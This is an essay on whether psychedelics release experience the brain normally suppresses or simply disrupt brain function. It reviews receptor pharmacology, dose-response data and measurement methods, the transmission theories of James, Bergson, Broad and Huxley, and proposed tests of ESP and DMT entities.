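# The Psychedelic Filter Hypothesis: Do Psychedelics Release Suppressed Experience or Disrupt the Brain?

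## What psychedelics do, and two ways to explain it

The psychedelic filter hypothesis holds that the brain normally limits what people experience, and that drugs such as LSD weaken this limit and let in experiences the sober brain keeps out. Its main rival holds that psychedelics impair the brain's ordinary processing and that the unusual experience is a by-product. Versions of both ideas go back to the nineteenth century, and the dispute now draws on brain scanning, pharmacology and the philosophy of mind.

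### The drugs and their receptor

Four drugs count as the classic psychedelics. LSD is made in the laboratory, and the Swiss chemist Albert Hofmann discovered its effects by accident in 1943. Psilocybin is the active compound in magic mushrooms, and the body quickly turns it into psilocin, which causes most of the effects. Mescaline comes from peyote and other cacti. DMT occurs in many plants and is the central ingredient of the drink ayahuasca. *Unifying Theories of Psychedelic Drug Effects* (Swanson, 2018), a review of 125 years of theorising, covers only these four. Many people also call ketamine and MDMA psychedelics, but those drugs work mainly through other mechanisms.

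All four drugs activate the serotonin 2A (5-HT2A) receptor, a protein on nerve cells that normally responds to the brain's own serotonin. As evidence of the receptor's role, Carhart-Harris and Friston (2019), in *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain*, point out that psychedelics that bind to it more readily tend to be more potent in humans and animals. Blocking the receptor is a more direct test. Klaiber, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *Acute dose-dependent effects of mescaline in a double-blind placebo-controlled study*, gave 16 healthy volunteers 800 mg of mescaline, once alone and once with ketanserin, a drug that blocks the receptor. On a scale from 0 to 100 for "any drug effect", the average peak was 92 with mescaline alone and 38 with ketanserin, and the effect lasted about 8 hours instead of 14.

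With ketanserin, the remaining effect (38) was about as strong as that of 200 mg of mescaline alone, so either the blockade was incomplete or some of the effect runs through other receptors. Klaiber and colleagues therefore conclude only that the 5-HT2A receptor is the primary route. Ketanserin can also shorten a trip already under way. *Trip killers*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which volunteers who took it an hour after 100 micrograms of LSD had trips lasting about 3.5 hours rather than 8.5, although their bodies cleared the LSD no faster.

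The receptor is most concentrated in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, especially in regions that combine information from many sources. According to *Default Mode Network Modulation by Psychedelics*, a systematic review, activating the receptor makes large cells deep in the cortex easier to excite, and groups of cells that normally fire together can stop firing in sync.

### From a sharper world to no self

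The psychedelic experience depends heavily on dose. Fortier-Davy and Millière (2020), in *The multi-dimensional approach to drug-induced states*, offer a rough scale for LSD. Between 25 and 75 micrograms (millionths of a gram), the world feels strange and surprising but does not look distorted. Between 75 and 150, real objects seem to morph. Above 150, people begin to see things that are not there.

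The borders are softer than this makes them sound. Hirschfeld, Prugger and colleagues (2023), in *Dose-response relationships of LSD-induced subjective experiences in humans*, pooled ratings from 16 studies at doses from 4 to 200 micrograms. Their curves for visual imagery leave zero at around 10 micrograms, and most of their curves flatten out near 100. (The low end is shaky, because only one of the 16 studies tested a dose between 20 and 50 micrograms.)

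The mildest effects are mainly changes in intensity. Colours look more saturated, textures and contours stand out, sounds seem richer, and ordinary objects may seem to carry a meaning they did not have before. As the effects get stronger, surfaces ripple, edges warp, and people agree with questionnaire items such as "I saw movement in things that weren't actually moving". People then see geometric patterns, often brightly coloured lattices that flow across the visual field. At higher doses, and especially with DMT, the patterns can give way to whole scenes with landscapes, cities, animals and non-human beings. Swanson notes that both the patterns and the scenes are more common with the eyes closed.

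Garcia-Romeu (2025) writes in *Deconstructing the trip treatment* that most drugs labelled "hallucinogens" rarely cause hallucinations in the strict sense, which are false perceptions that the person takes to be real. They much more often cause visions that people know to be unreal, distortions of things that are really there, and synaesthesia, in which, for example, a sound triggers a colour.

The sense of time changes too, and moments can lose their usual order, making it hard to follow how one leads to the next. The sense of self may soften a little at low doses, with more insight into one's own habits, and may disappear altogether at high doses. Researchers call this ego dissolution, and the questionnaire items for it include "I felt at one with the universe" and "All notion of self and identity dissolved away". Swanson reports that it is more likely at higher doses, but the relation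 is loose. In *Alterations of consciousness and mystical-type experiences after acute LSD in humans* (2017), Liechti, Dolder and Schmid report an average ego-dissolution score of 49 out of 100 after one dose of LSD and 53 after double that dose, a negligible difference given the standard errors of 6 and 10.

Psychedelics usually impair thinking. People describe their thoughts as muddled or wandering, and they do worse on standard tests of working memory and directed attention, although Swanson cites evidence that experienced users are less impaired.

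Higher doses do not simply add to the effects of lower ones. Fortier-Davy and Millière note that low doses of LSD and psilocybin can make people think about themselves more, while medium and high doses can stop such thoughts entirely. High doses can also leave people perceiving less. One user who took around 500 micrograms of LSD reported that the surroundings turned black and red and that vision almost failed. This is a single anecdote from a website, but it is a reason not to assume that a stronger trip always brings richer experience. Personality, mood, expectation and surroundings, which researchers call "set and setting", also matter. They seem to matter most for feelings of unity, bliss and spirituality, since the average ratings of these in Hirschfeld and colleagues' LSD data are much less certain than those of visual change.

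Most of this knowledge comes from two of the four drugs, psilocybin and LSD. *Synergistic, multi-level understanding of psychedelics*, a set of meta-analyses, includes 44 studies of subjective experience, of which 25 concern psilocybin, 14 LSD and 5 DMT.

### How researchers measure the experience

The simplest instrument is a line on which volunteers repeatedly mark the strength of the drug effect during the session, from "not at all" to "extremely". The marks show how the effect rises and falls over time. Klaiber and colleagues used such lines to compare doses of mescaline, and the average peak rose from 16 at 100 mg to 33 at 200 mg, 60 at 400 mg and 92 at 800 mg.

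Researchers measure the character of the experience, as opposed to its strength, with questionnaires that volunteers fill in afterwards. *Dose–response relationships of psilocybin-induced subjective experiences in humans* (Hirschfeld and Schmidt, 2021) calls these the gold standard. In the most common one, the Altered States of Consciousness Rating Scale, volunteers rate 94 statements from "No, not more than usual" (0%) to "Yes, much more than usual" (100%). Researchers combine the answers into scales such as "elementary imagery", "disembodiment" or "experience of unity". The Mystical Experience Questionnaire has 30 statements. Its makers drew the statements from writings on mysticism, and its earliest version was used in the "Good Friday Experiment", which compared people on psilocybin with people on a placebo. The Hallucinogen Rating Scale was developed from interviews with people who had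 smoked DMT.

A score is therefore a person's judgement of how much a remembered state differed from their remembered normal, marked on a line that has no units. Two people who both mark 50% may not have had equally strong experiences. Scores also depend on which statements the questionnaire includes. One based on mystical literature will detect mystical features well, but no questionnaire will record a feature it doesn't ask about.

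### How researchers measure the brain

Functional MRI, the most widely used method, records the oxygen in blood. Nerve cells use more oxygen when they become more active, and blood flow to the area then increases by more than they need. This lowers the proportion of deoxyhaemoglobin, the form of haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen. Deoxyhaemoglobin disturbs the scanner's magnetic field, so the signal gets stronger when there is less of it. As *Assessment of brainstem function and haemodynamics by MRI* explains, the signal measures nerve-cell activity only indirectly and lags it by a few seconds.

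In most brain-imaging studies of psychedelics, volunteers lie in the scanner without a task. Researchers then calculate functional connectivity, which is how closely the signals from two brain regions rise and fall together. It does not show that one region drives the other, or even that a nerve fibre joins them. *An international mega-analysis of psychedelic drug effects on brain circuit function* (2026) covers the largest collection of such scans, from 267 people in 11 datasets.

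Blood-flow imaging measures one component of that signal, the amount of blood reaching each region. Arterial spin labelling does this in an MRI scanner by magnetically tagging the blood, without an injection. Positron emission tomography (PET) can do it with radioactive water. Both methods depend on neurovascular coupling, the link between nerve-cell activity and local blood flow. A drug that alters this link could change the readings without changing the activity.

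Glucose PET uses a radioactive compound similar to glucose, which cells take up as they would ordinary sugar. The scan shows how much glucose each brain region has been consuming, which reflects the cells' activity more directly than blood flow does. But each image averages over many minutes, so it can't isolate a vision that lasted thirty seconds.

Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) are much faster, tracking brain activity from one millisecond to the next. EEG records small voltages at the scalp, and MEG records the magnetic fields just outside it. Both mostly detect the synchronized activity of large numbers of cells, so the signal shrinks if the cells fall out of sync, even when each cell is as active as before.

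Yaden, Johnson and colleagues (2021) complain in *Psychedelics and Consciousness* that brain "entropy", roughly the disorder or unpredictability of brain activity, can refer to quite different measurements. Some researchers have calculated it from electrical or magnetic rhythms at the scalp and others from slow changes in blood oxygen, so a result from one method need not confirm a result from the other.

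### Let through, or gone wrong?

Suppose somebody takes LSD, closes their eyes and sees a golden lattice turning slowly. The receptor account explains how the drug acts on the brain, but not whether the sober brain had been shutting the lattice out or the drugged brain is producing it by mistake. Early researchers already leaned towards one explanation or the other in the names they chose. Some called the drugs psychotomimetic, "psychosis-mimicking", before the psychiatrist Humphry Osmond proposed psychedelic, "mind-manifesting".

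There are two versions of the idea that psychedelics let something through. On the transmission view, the brain limits consciousness but does not produce it, much as a valve limits a flow of water. A psychedelic opens the valve, and the person becomes aware of more of what was already there.

On the release view, the brain produces all experience but normally suppresses part of what it could produce. Carhart-Harris and Friston think of the brain as constantly predicting its input. They propose that psychedelics relax its high-level expectations and so release information that those expectations had suppressed.

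On the disruption view, psychedelics impair normal brain processing, and the trip is what that impairment is like for the person. The drug uncovers nothing, just as a blow to the head does not uncover the stars people see afterward.

The filter hypothesis covers both the transmission view and the release view, which are easy to confuse. According to Swanson, neither Osmond nor the novelist Aldous Huxley, who popularized the image of the brain as a valve, made clear whether the drugs reveal more of the mind or more of the world.

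### Four things "more experience" can mean

This talk of narrowing and widening assumes that there can be more or less experience. People on psychedelics often report expanded awareness, but the phrase "more experience" is ambiguous.

It can mean more contents, so that the person is aware of more things at once. It can mean more vivid contents, as when the same red curtain looks redder. It can mean more kinds of content, such as seeing a sound or feeling no boundary between oneself and the room, which many people never do sober. Or it can mean more information about the world, so that the person would pick up facts that a sober person misses.

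Experience can easily increase in some of these senses but not others. Somebody who sees lattices moving across a blank wall is aware of more things than before, and probably of more kinds of thing, but learns nothing new about the wall. Theorists do not always keep the meanings separate. Carhart-Harris and Friston, for instance, combine two of them when they define the "richness" of experience as its diversity and vividness.

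There is also no obvious way to add the four up. In *Dimensions of consciousness and the psychedelic state*, Bayne and Carter (2018) reviewed laboratory findings on LSD and psilocybin. They found that some aspects of consciousness were enhanced but many of the abilities associated with it were seriously impaired, and concluded that the psychedelic state is not a "higher" one. Fortier-Davy and Millière broadly agree and add a warning about scoring people on several dimensions at once. Alice may be richer and taller than Bob and have higher blood pressure, but there is no overall quantity that she has more of.

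Each meaning needs its own evidence. Ratings can measure vividness, and descriptions of the trip can show new kinds of content, if people report accurately. The number of things in awareness at once is harder to measure, because counting them takes attention and memory, which the drugs impair. Claims about information are the easiest to check independently, because an experimenter can set a task with a right answer, such as spotting a faint movement on a screen. A volunteer could rate the room's colours 90 out of 100 for vividness and still do worse at that task than on placebo.

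## The view that the brain limits a consciousness it does not produce

The transmission view is the older version of the filter hypothesis, and its best-known statement is William James's *Human Immortality* (1898). By the 1890s physiologists had tied sight, hearing and speech to particular regions of the brain, and many educated people concluded that a mind could not outlast its brain. James, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, argued that this conclusion does not follow. He accepted the formula "Thought is a function of the brain" and asked what sort of function it might be.

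James distinguished three ways in which one thing can depend on another. A kettle has a productive function because it makes steam, and if it breaks there is no more steam. The trigger of a crossbow has a releasing function because it removes the catch that holds the string but supplies none of the force of the shot. Coloured glass and organ keys have a transmissive function. The glass determines which light gets through and the keys let air into the pipes, but neither makes what it transmits. James proposed that the brain might transmit consciousness in the same way.

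On this view, consciousness would exist before any brain did, and each brain would let a little of it through, narrowed and altered by that brain's peculiarities. At death, one person's stream of consciousness would stop, but its source would remain. On the release view, the brain would both produce experience and release it, so nothing would be left after the brain's destruction. James did not say what the source was, but his notes to the lecture allow for a single world-mind or many minds, provided that they are larger than ours.

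### From a hidden self to a valve

James was not the first to hold this view. He quotes at length from *Riddles of the Sphinx* by the philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, who thought of matter as a casing around consciousness. In Schiller's view, the casing of a simple animal lets very little consciousness through, and a complex nervous system has more openings. He also argued that if matter holds consciousness back, we need to explain why we forget, rather than how we remember, which is the usual question.

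Frederic Myers, the leading figure among the "psychical researchers" who investigated mediums and apparitions, believed that the hidden consciousness lies within each person's own mind, as a much larger "subliminal" self continuous with ordinary awareness. According to Marshall's *The brain doesn't create consciousness*, James, Myers and others took cases of multiple personality as evidence that other streams of consciousness run alongside the everyday one. On this view, the hidden experience is going on now, although the person can't notice it.

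The French philosopher Henri Bergson explained why the brain would narrow consciousness. Peter Sjöstedt-Hughes sets out Bergson's theory in a chapter of Lovering's *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophy and Psychoactive Drug Use* (2024). Bergson held that we perceive only the parts of the world that our bodies can act on. We do not see ultraviolet light, for example, because seeing it was of no use to our ancestors. He thought that we see part of the object itself, not an inner copy of it, so even the green is really in the grass. He thought memory was selective in the same way. A person's whole past survives without being stored in the brain, and the brain admits only the memories that are useful at the moment. If somebody suddenly loses all interest in acting, as can happen to people who think they are about to die, the whole past may come back at once.

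Bergson took psychical research seriously too and published a text on it in 1913. Murakami concludes in *How did Bergson come to be interested in psychical researches?* that Bergson regarded it as the newest of the sciences. But it was the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad who made psychical research the main reason for believing Bergson's theory.

Broad (1949), in *The Relevance of Psychical Research to Philosophy*, starts from the ordinary account of perception, in which an object affects a sense organ, a nerve carries a signal to the brain, and an event in the brain gives rise to a sensation. This account has no place for telepathy and precognition, which Broad believed experiments had established. He thought they might be easier to fit in if everybody is potentially in touch with everything, and if the work of the brain, nerves and sense organs is "in the main eliminative and not productive".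 He offered this as an impression, not a result, and thought philosophers should take the idea more seriously.

On 10 April 1953 Aldous Huxley wrote to Humphry Osmond that the most satisfactory working hypothesis about the mind was roughly Bergson's, in which the brain is a device for "limiting, and making selections from, the enormous possible world of consciousness". He listed mescaline, disease, emotional shock, art and mystical enlightenment as things that could inhibit the device. He took mescaline for the first time on 4 May, with Osmond supervising. His trip can't count as an independent discovery of what the theory describes, because he already had the theory in mind.

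In *The Doors of Perception*, his 1954 book about taking mescaline, Huxley compared the brain to a reducing valve, a device that lowers the pressure of the water in a pipe. He proposed that each of us is potentially "Mind at Large", that the brain lets through only a "measly trickle" suited to keeping an animal alive, and that mescaline loosens the valve. Bergson had suggested something similar in 1932, when he wrote that the nitrous oxide James inhaled had removed an obstacle to a mystical experience rather than caused it. But Huxley made the idea central, and his image of the valve is the one people remember.

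Huxley also went well beyond Bergson, who thought that we could in principle recover our whole past but denied that anybody could take in the whole universe at once. That idea comes from Broad's summary of Bergson, which Huxley misquoted. Broad had written that each person is "potentially" capable of perceiving what is happening "anywhere" in the universe. Huxley's version leaves out "potentially" and changes "anywhere" to "everywhere", which turns an ability to perceive any one thing into an ability to perceive everything at once. Sjöstedt-Hughes also notes that the quotation comes from an article on psychical research, where Broad was concerned with telepathy, not drugs.

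Bergson and Huxley disagreed about time as well. Bergson held that reality consists entirely of change. Huxley had long been drawn to Vedanta, a family of Indian philosophies, and to its idea of a timeless consciousness behind appearances. As late as 1952 he was criticising Bergson on this point. In *The Doors of Perception* he accepted both the timeless and the changing as fundamental, but he never explained how they fit together.

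If Bergson is right, a psychedelic should bring back forgotten parts of a person's own life and let them perceive more of what is in front of them, whereas if Huxley is right, it could give them knowledge of facts from anywhere.

### The argument from dependence

The main argument for the view has changed little since James. It has three premises and a modest conclusion:

1. Experience depends on the brain: change the brain and the experience changes.
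2. A thing can depend on something that does not produce it, as the flow of water depends on the tap.
3. If the brain transmitted consciousness, experience would change with the brain in the same ways as it would if the brain produced it.
4. So the fact that experience changes with the brain is no evidence that the brain produces it.

Everyone in the dispute accepts that experience depends on the brain, as the mescaline trial with ketanserin illustrates. Masi (2023), in *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, mentions an experiment in which researchers woke macaque monkeys from stable anaesthesia by stimulating the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The natural interpretation is that the stimulation restarted the production of consciousness, but a follower of James would say that it reopened the channel through which consciousness passes.

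Masi says that inferring from such findings that the brain produces consciousness confuses correlation with causation. This is not quite right, because researchers who give volunteers a drug or a placebo, or stimulate a monkey's brain, are intervening, and they do learn that the change in the brain causes the change in experience (or at least, with the monkeys, in behaviour). The transmission view can accept all of this, since turning a tap changes the flow of water without producing the water. The interventions leave open whether the brain produces consciousness or only transmits it.

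The second premise is plainly true, but its supporting examples make the view look more plausible than they should. Marshall compares the brain to an air-conditioning unit, a tap and a window blind, none of which produces what passes through it. We know this because we can go outside and feel the air, follow the pipe to the reservoir, or raise the blind and see the sun. If we had only ever found water at taps, it would be reasonable to suspect that taps made it. Nobody has yet found consciousness apart from a brain, so the analogies show that the transmission view is possible but give no reason to think it likely.

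James's main argument needed no more than that. He wanted to show that immortality was "not at all impossible", and the argument works as a reply to somebody who claims that physiology has ruled out survival after death.

### What the extra consciousness explains

James went on to argue that transmission is the better theory. He first treated the two theories as level "for polemic purposes", because nobody can explain how a brain would produce or transmit consciousness. He then listed points in favour of transmission.

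One of them is economy. If brains produce consciousness, something inexplicable happens afresh in every brain. If they transmit it, consciousness already exists and nobody has to explain its repeated creation. But transmission also has to happen in every brain, and James admits that how it happens is "unimaginable". The transmission view therefore leaves just as many events unexplained, and it also assumes an unobserved source of consciousness.

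Another is its fit with the "threshold" of Gustav Fechner, the German founder of the experimental study of sensation. Fechner had proposed that activity in the nervous system must reach a certain level before any consciousness occurs, and that this level rises in drowsiness and falls in states of great clarity. James thought this matched a barrier that rises and falls. It does, but it fits production equally well, because a brain that produces consciousness could also need to reach a certain level of activity first, just as water has to reach a certain temperature before a kettle produces steam.

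James also thought it an advantage that the theory agrees with idealist philosophy, in which mind is the basic reality, but this will appeal only to idealists. His remaining argument rests on two factual claims. He believed that some mediums knew things about their visitors that they could not have seen, heard or guessed, and that some people had visions of a distant person at the moment of that person's death. If consciousness already exists beyond the brain, such knowledge might already exist there too, and a lowered barrier would let it in. Of the advantages James listed, only this one could be evidence against the view that brains produce experience.

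To compare two theories in the light of some evidence, one multiplies their prior odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the theories give the evidence. If every correlation between brain and experience is equally probable whether the brain transmits consciousness or produces it, that ratio is 1, and no number of correlations will change the odds. People will then keep their initial beliefs, which differ. In a survey that Masi cites, 51.9% of philosophers called themselves physicalists, 32.1% non-physicalists and 15.9% something else.

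### Could anything count against it?

Schiller wrote proudly that no evidence for materialism could affect his explanation, since an injury that destroys the seat of consciousness would look the same as one that destroys the means of showing it. To a modern reader this sounds like admitting a weakness, because a theory that fits every possible observation doesn't explain why we make the observations we do.

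The charge that this view is untestable is sometimes unfair. The bare claim that the brain produces consciousness is not much easier to refute with correlations, and many respectable theories become testable only when someone fills in the details. But if brains produce experience and learn about the world only through the senses, a person should never be able, for example, to read a hidden number without any signal reaching them. The transmission view allows such things but does not require them, so its supporters can count a success as evidence for it without counting a failure as evidence against it.

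A more specific reason for suspicion is that defenders of the view disagree about whether more brain activity lets in more consciousness or less. James thought the barrier was lowest "when the brain is in full activity", so that a busy brain lets in a great deal and a sleeping brain very little. Huxley thought the brain's ordinary activity was itself the restriction, and that mescaline loosened it by inhibiting that activity. Arora (2025), in *The spiritual core of the hard problem*, follows Huxley and counts reduced activity in some brain regions on psychedelics as support, though what the scans show is disputed. If the scans had shown more activity everywhere, a defender could have cited James and claimed support for the view. For brain activity to test the view, its defenders would have to say in advance which activity limits consciousness and what should happen to experience when that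 activity falls.

The psychologist Edward Kelly, lead author of *Irreducible Mind* (2007), accepts the challenge in a way that Schiller did not. He and his colleagues argue that the view has evidence of its own, citing psychical research and reports of vivid experiences during cardiac arrest or deep anaesthesia, when the brain should not have been able to support any. This is the right kind of evidence, since it would be very surprising if brains produced consciousness, but the argument depends entirely on whether it is reliable. For reports from a failing brain, the timing of the experience matters a good deal, because someone who wakes with a memory of it may have had it while losing or regaining consciousness.

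### Why would a limiter shape experience in such detail?

The brain seems to determine much of what consciousness is like, not just how much of it there is. Activity in one region accompanies seeing and activity in another accompanies speaking, and a drug that activates a single receptor can make a person see moving lattices instead of a blank wall. These effects are odd if the brain only limits consciousness.

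Defenders of the transmission view reply that filters can shape as well as limit. James chose his examples with this in mind. The vocal cords don't make the air that passes through them, but they give it the character of one person's voice. Marshall's air conditioner cools and cleans the air, and his list of what a brain might do includes "condition" and "modify" as well as "filter" and "transmit".

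But the more the brain shapes experience, the less a drug can reveal. Suppose someone sees a golden lattice on LSD. If the lattice was already in the wider consciousness and the drug let it in, it is puzzling that what normally comes through fits the person's own eyes, memories and language so closely, and that people do not regularly receive someone else's childhood memories. If the source provides only bare awareness and the brain gives it the form of a lattice, then the lattice is the brain's work, as it is on the release and disruption views, and the wider consciousness does not explain why the person sees a lattice rather than something else. Masi comes close to this second position when he suggests that awareness itself might not be physical even if memory and basic sensory processing belong to the brain. This view is consistent, but anyone who holds it must give up Huxley's claim that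 the drug reveals more of reality.

The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup avoids this choice by denying that the brain is a separate object that acts on consciousness. In his "analytic idealism", everything is mental, and a person is a partly closed-off process within a larger mind. A brain is what that process looks like from outside. He compares the brain to a whirlpool, which does not produce the water in a stream but is itself water moving in a certain way. On this account, we should expect brain and experience to match in detail, because the brain is how the experience appears to somebody else.

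Kastrup's answer removes the difficulty about detail, but it builds the match between brain activity and experience into the theory from the start, so finding a match cannot count for or against it. It also makes the language of valves and filters misleading, since a whirlpool does not hold anything back. The remaining testable claim is that experience should broaden when the whirlpool weakens and brain activity weakens with it.

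### Information from outside the brain

Huxley expected some people to have extrasensory perceptions as the valve began to leak. If a person on a psychedelic reliably learned facts that could not have reached their senses, it would be very hard to maintain that the drug merely disturbs the brain or releases what the brain already contains.

Telepathy would not prove the transmission view, however, because an unknown signal could travel from one brain to another, as a radio broadcast does. Broad thought this unlikely because, in the reports he trusted, telepathy did not get weaker or slower with distance, and some of the knowledge concerned events that had not happened yet. He also imagined a case that a signal could hardly explain. A man reads and understands a passage of metaphysics in Sanskrit, and at about the same time a distant friend who knows no Sanskrit feels moved to write down the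 same thought in English. A broadcast of the sounds or letter shapes would not carry the meaning. Broad knew of no well-established case like this.

The experiments that persuaded Broad are now discredited. The mathematician Samuel Soal had tested Basil Shackleton, who tried to guess which of five animals was on a card that an assistant was looking at in the next room. The cards came about 2.5 seconds apart. Shackleton's guesses tended to match the next card rather than the one the assistant was looking at, and Broad gives the odds against this happening by luck as about 10 to the power of 35 to 1. When the assistant touched the cards without looking at them, the guesses fell to chance. "There can be no doubt that the events described happened," Broad wrote. In 1978 Betty Markwick showed that Soal had tampered with his data. She found extra digits in his lists of random numbers, and most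 of these digits matched Shackleton's successes. Without them, his scores were no better than chance.

Broad also cited experiments by others, including J. B. Rhine in the United States and G. N. M. Tyrrell in Britain. But he chose Soal's as his one example of the whole field, and he wrote the passage Huxley borrowed in response to it. A reader of *The Doors of Perception* would not know this. Huxley used Broad's conclusion to interpret the great intensity with which he saw a vase of flowers and the legs of a chair, an experience the other views can explain as well.

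Researchers began to test for extrasensory perception under psychedelics in the 1950s. Some asked volunteers to guess cards, as Rhine and Soal had done. Others asked them to describe whatever came to mind, and a judge compared the description with a hidden picture or object. The psychologist David Luke has reviewed these trials and the much larger body of anecdotes, and has critiqued the trials' methods. Guessing cards is easy to score but extremely dull, and people on LSD soon lose interest. Free descriptions hold their attention, but the judge has to decide what counts as a match, and a long report full of colours, spirals and faces will resemble many pictures. Many of the early trials were also small and had no proper comparison with a placebo.

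Research on extrasensory perception has not produced an effect that others can repeat at will. Wittmann (2026), in *Beyond self, time, and space*, is sympathetic to the subject but describes the effects as small, the replications as inconsistent and the phenomenon as elusive. He suggests that striking cases arise in emotionally important moments that a laboratory can't reproduce. This may be true, and it would also explain why the best cases always come from places where nobody can check them. He adds that mystical states on psychedelics resemble descriptions of a consciousness beyond space and time. But a feeling of timelessness doesn't give someone knowledge of another time, and only such knowledge would help to decide between the views.

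The lack of a clear result weakens the transmission view but hardly refutes it. Suppose a defender had expected an even chance of solid evidence after seventy years of looking, while a sceptic had put the chance at 1%. Failure to find it then multiplies the odds on transmission by 0.5/0.99, which cuts them roughly in half. The odds would barely change for a defender who never expected laboratory evidence.

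### Asking the beings for a number

The non-human beings that people report meeting on DMT often seem intelligent and independent of the user. Some users conclude that the drug puts them in contact with minds that really exist. This idea differs from Huxley's single Mind at Large, but it resembles the transmission view, since James allowed for many minds beyond the brain.

Rodriguez (2006), in *A Methodology for Studying Various Interpretations of the N,N-dimethyltryptamine-Induced Alternate Reality*, proposed asking the beings that people report meeting on DMT to do arithmetic. A volunteer would memorise the product of two primes, such as 23467 (31 × 757), take DMT, ask the beings for the factors and bring back the answer. Finding the factors gets very hard for the volunteer as the numbers grow, but the experimenter can easily check the answer by multiplying them. Rodriguez also suggested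 having one person leave a message with the beings for another to collect.

Rodriguez's numbers are too small. Anyone can factor 23467 by dividing it by the primes in order, because the eleventh, 31, works. A correct answer might come from the volunteer's own brain, or from having seen the example before. Numbers of around 200 digits would rule this out, but *Break Out of the Simulation Day*, an online essay on such tests, argues that hardly anyone could recite 200 digits on DMT and then remember the long answer. The factors together have about as many digits as the number, so even one of two equally long factors would have about 100 digits. Rodriguez estimates that a volunteer has only about five minutes with the beings.

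The only attempt on record seems to be informal. Singing to the Plants' *Testing the Spirits* (2007) reports that James Kent, a former magazine editor, asked a DMT "elf" for a prime factor of 23788. The elf showed him a snack cake undulating on a rotating lotus. The number was a poor choice because it is even, so 2 would have been a correct answer.

In 2026 the idea returned in a form that is easier to carry out. UC Irvine's *A new theory says DMT entities might be real* (2026) announces a preprint by the psychologist Donald Hoffman, the neurobiologist Andrew Gallimore and Niffe Hermansson. Hoffman believes that reality consists of interacting conscious agents and that the physical world is something like a user interface. The three propose that DMT changes this interface so that users perceive other agents. According to The Debrief's *DMT Users Have Described Encounters with Non-Human Intelligences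 for Decades*, they plan to use a slow infusion that can keep a person in the DMT state for up to an hour. In one experiment, a computer in a sealed room shows either blue or yellow at random, and the volunteer tries to learn the colour from a being. In another, two volunteers in separate rooms try to pass a random word to each other through a being they both meet.

The colour test is much better than the number test, because the volunteer has almost nothing to remember and the odds are easy to calculate. A volunteer would guess 20 colours correctly in a row by luck about once in a million attempts. A weaker effect would take more trials to detect. In a set of 100 trials, luck alone gives 60 or more correct answers about once in 35 sets.

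A failure would be much harder to interpret. Hoffman's Trace Institute advertises predictions that can "falsify, or lend credence to" the idea that some of the beings are real minds. Yet according to the preprint, nobody can guarantee the beings' cooperation, so a run of wrong answers might only mean that they chose not to help. Hallucination is also the preprint's default explanation. The main reason it gives for doubting this is that people from different cultures report similar beings, which are rarely human. Rodriguez had already noted a simpler explanation for the similarity: DMT may act on the parts of the brain that represent humanlike figures, which are much the same in everybody.

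As of The Debrief's report, no study had directly tested whether the beings are anything more than hallucinations. The number test is still a proposal and has received only one answer, a joke, and the colour test is still a plan.

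## The view that the brain holds back experiences of its own

The release view keeps Huxley's idea that the sober brain narrows experience, but on this view the brain itself produces the experiences it holds back. This is compatible with ordinary neuroscience, so the view does not need evidence of telepathy or of beings that can factor numbers. Neuroscientists who compare psychedelics to opening a filter usually mean something like this.

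### Inhibiting an inhibitor

On this view, the drug inhibits something that was itself inhibiting an experience. Bergson described the effect of nitrous oxide as "an inhibition of what inhibited it". Swanson finds the same idea in the psychiatrist John Smythies, who worked with Osmond. In 1956 Smythies suggested that mescaline inhibits a brain function that "specifically inhibits the mescaline phenomena from developing in the sensory fields". Osmond (1957), in *The Exploration of Experience*, credited James with the idea that nitrous oxide briefly reveals a mental disposition that is "always potentially present". Osmond was choosing a new name for the drugs at the time, and he considered but did not choose "psychelytic", meaning mind-releasing.

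The idea of inhibiting an inhibitor leaves open where the released experience comes from. Bergson could use it while believing that the brain does not produce consciousness. On the release view, both the inhibitor and what it inhibits are in the brain.

Some parts of the nervous system do suppress others. If you run a finger along the sole of a baby's foot, the big toe usually goes up. As the pathways from the cortex to the spinal cord mature, they suppress this reflex, and an adult's toes curl down instead. A stroke that damages those pathways can make the toe go up again, because the old circuit is still there and is no longer suppressed.

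The Victorian neurologist John Hughlings Jackson concluded from disorders of this sort that damage takes away the most complex functions first and releases simpler ones that they had controlled. Osmond knew the principle and thought that psychedelics were an exception to it, because the brain on these drugs is impaired but acts "more subtly and complexly than when it is normal". His only evidence was the experience itself, and he added that people who had not had it were in no position to explain it. But he had found a real difficulty. The toe reflex is much cruder than walking, so if psychedelics also work by release, either the experience they release is cruder than the normal kind or someone has to explain why this case is different.

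Another difficulty is that activating the 5-HT2A receptor makes nerve cells more likely to fire, which seems the wrong way to remove a restriction. Swanson points out that the overall effect need not be excitation, since some of the excited cells may be inhibitory and will quieten the cells they connect to. A group of cells may also suppress others only when its members fire in step, so exciting them out of step would weaken the suppression. Either mechanism would make an inhibitor less effective, but we cannot tell from the receptor's action on a single cell whether either occurs.

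Huxley and Osmond also used the idea to explain why drugs that seemed to mimic madness could help psychiatric patients. They reasoned that a filter that is always too tight makes a person's life rigid and dull, while one that is always too leaky lets in so much that the person becomes confused or hallucinates. Opening a tight filter for a few hours might therefore help a patient, even though it would look like psychosis. The idea would also help explain why trips differ so much, because what comes out would depend on the person's memories, mood and surroundings. However, nobody had yet said what the filter was made of.

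### Two claims about a sober person

The release view has two forms, which are easy to run together because the same trip report suits both.

Suppose a woman is reading in her kitchen while the refrigerator hums. When the hum stops, it seems to her that she had been hearing it all along without noticing. If she is right, the hum was part of her experience the whole time. According to one form of the release view, sober people have a great deal of hidden experience like this, except that they couldn't notice it even if they tried.

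Now suppose she shuts her eyes and presses gently on the lids, and rings of light appear. Nobody thinks she was experiencing the rings before she pressed. Her visual system could already produce them, and the pressure triggered them. According to the other form of the release view, the brain has a similar latent capacity to produce psychedelic visions, but a drug brings them on by weakening an inhibitor.

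The two forms make different claims about a sober person looking at a blank wall. If the golden lattice of an LSD trip is hidden experience, she is having it now, and her report that she sees only a wall is incomplete. If the lattice is a latent capacity, her report may be accurate, because the lattice is not part of her present experience, just as an upturned toe is not part of her present posture.

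Strictly speaking, the hidden-experience version involves less expansion than the latent-capacity version, though it sounds bolder. If the person was already experiencing the lattice, the drug only lets her notice it. In the latent-capacity version, the drug produces a new experience.

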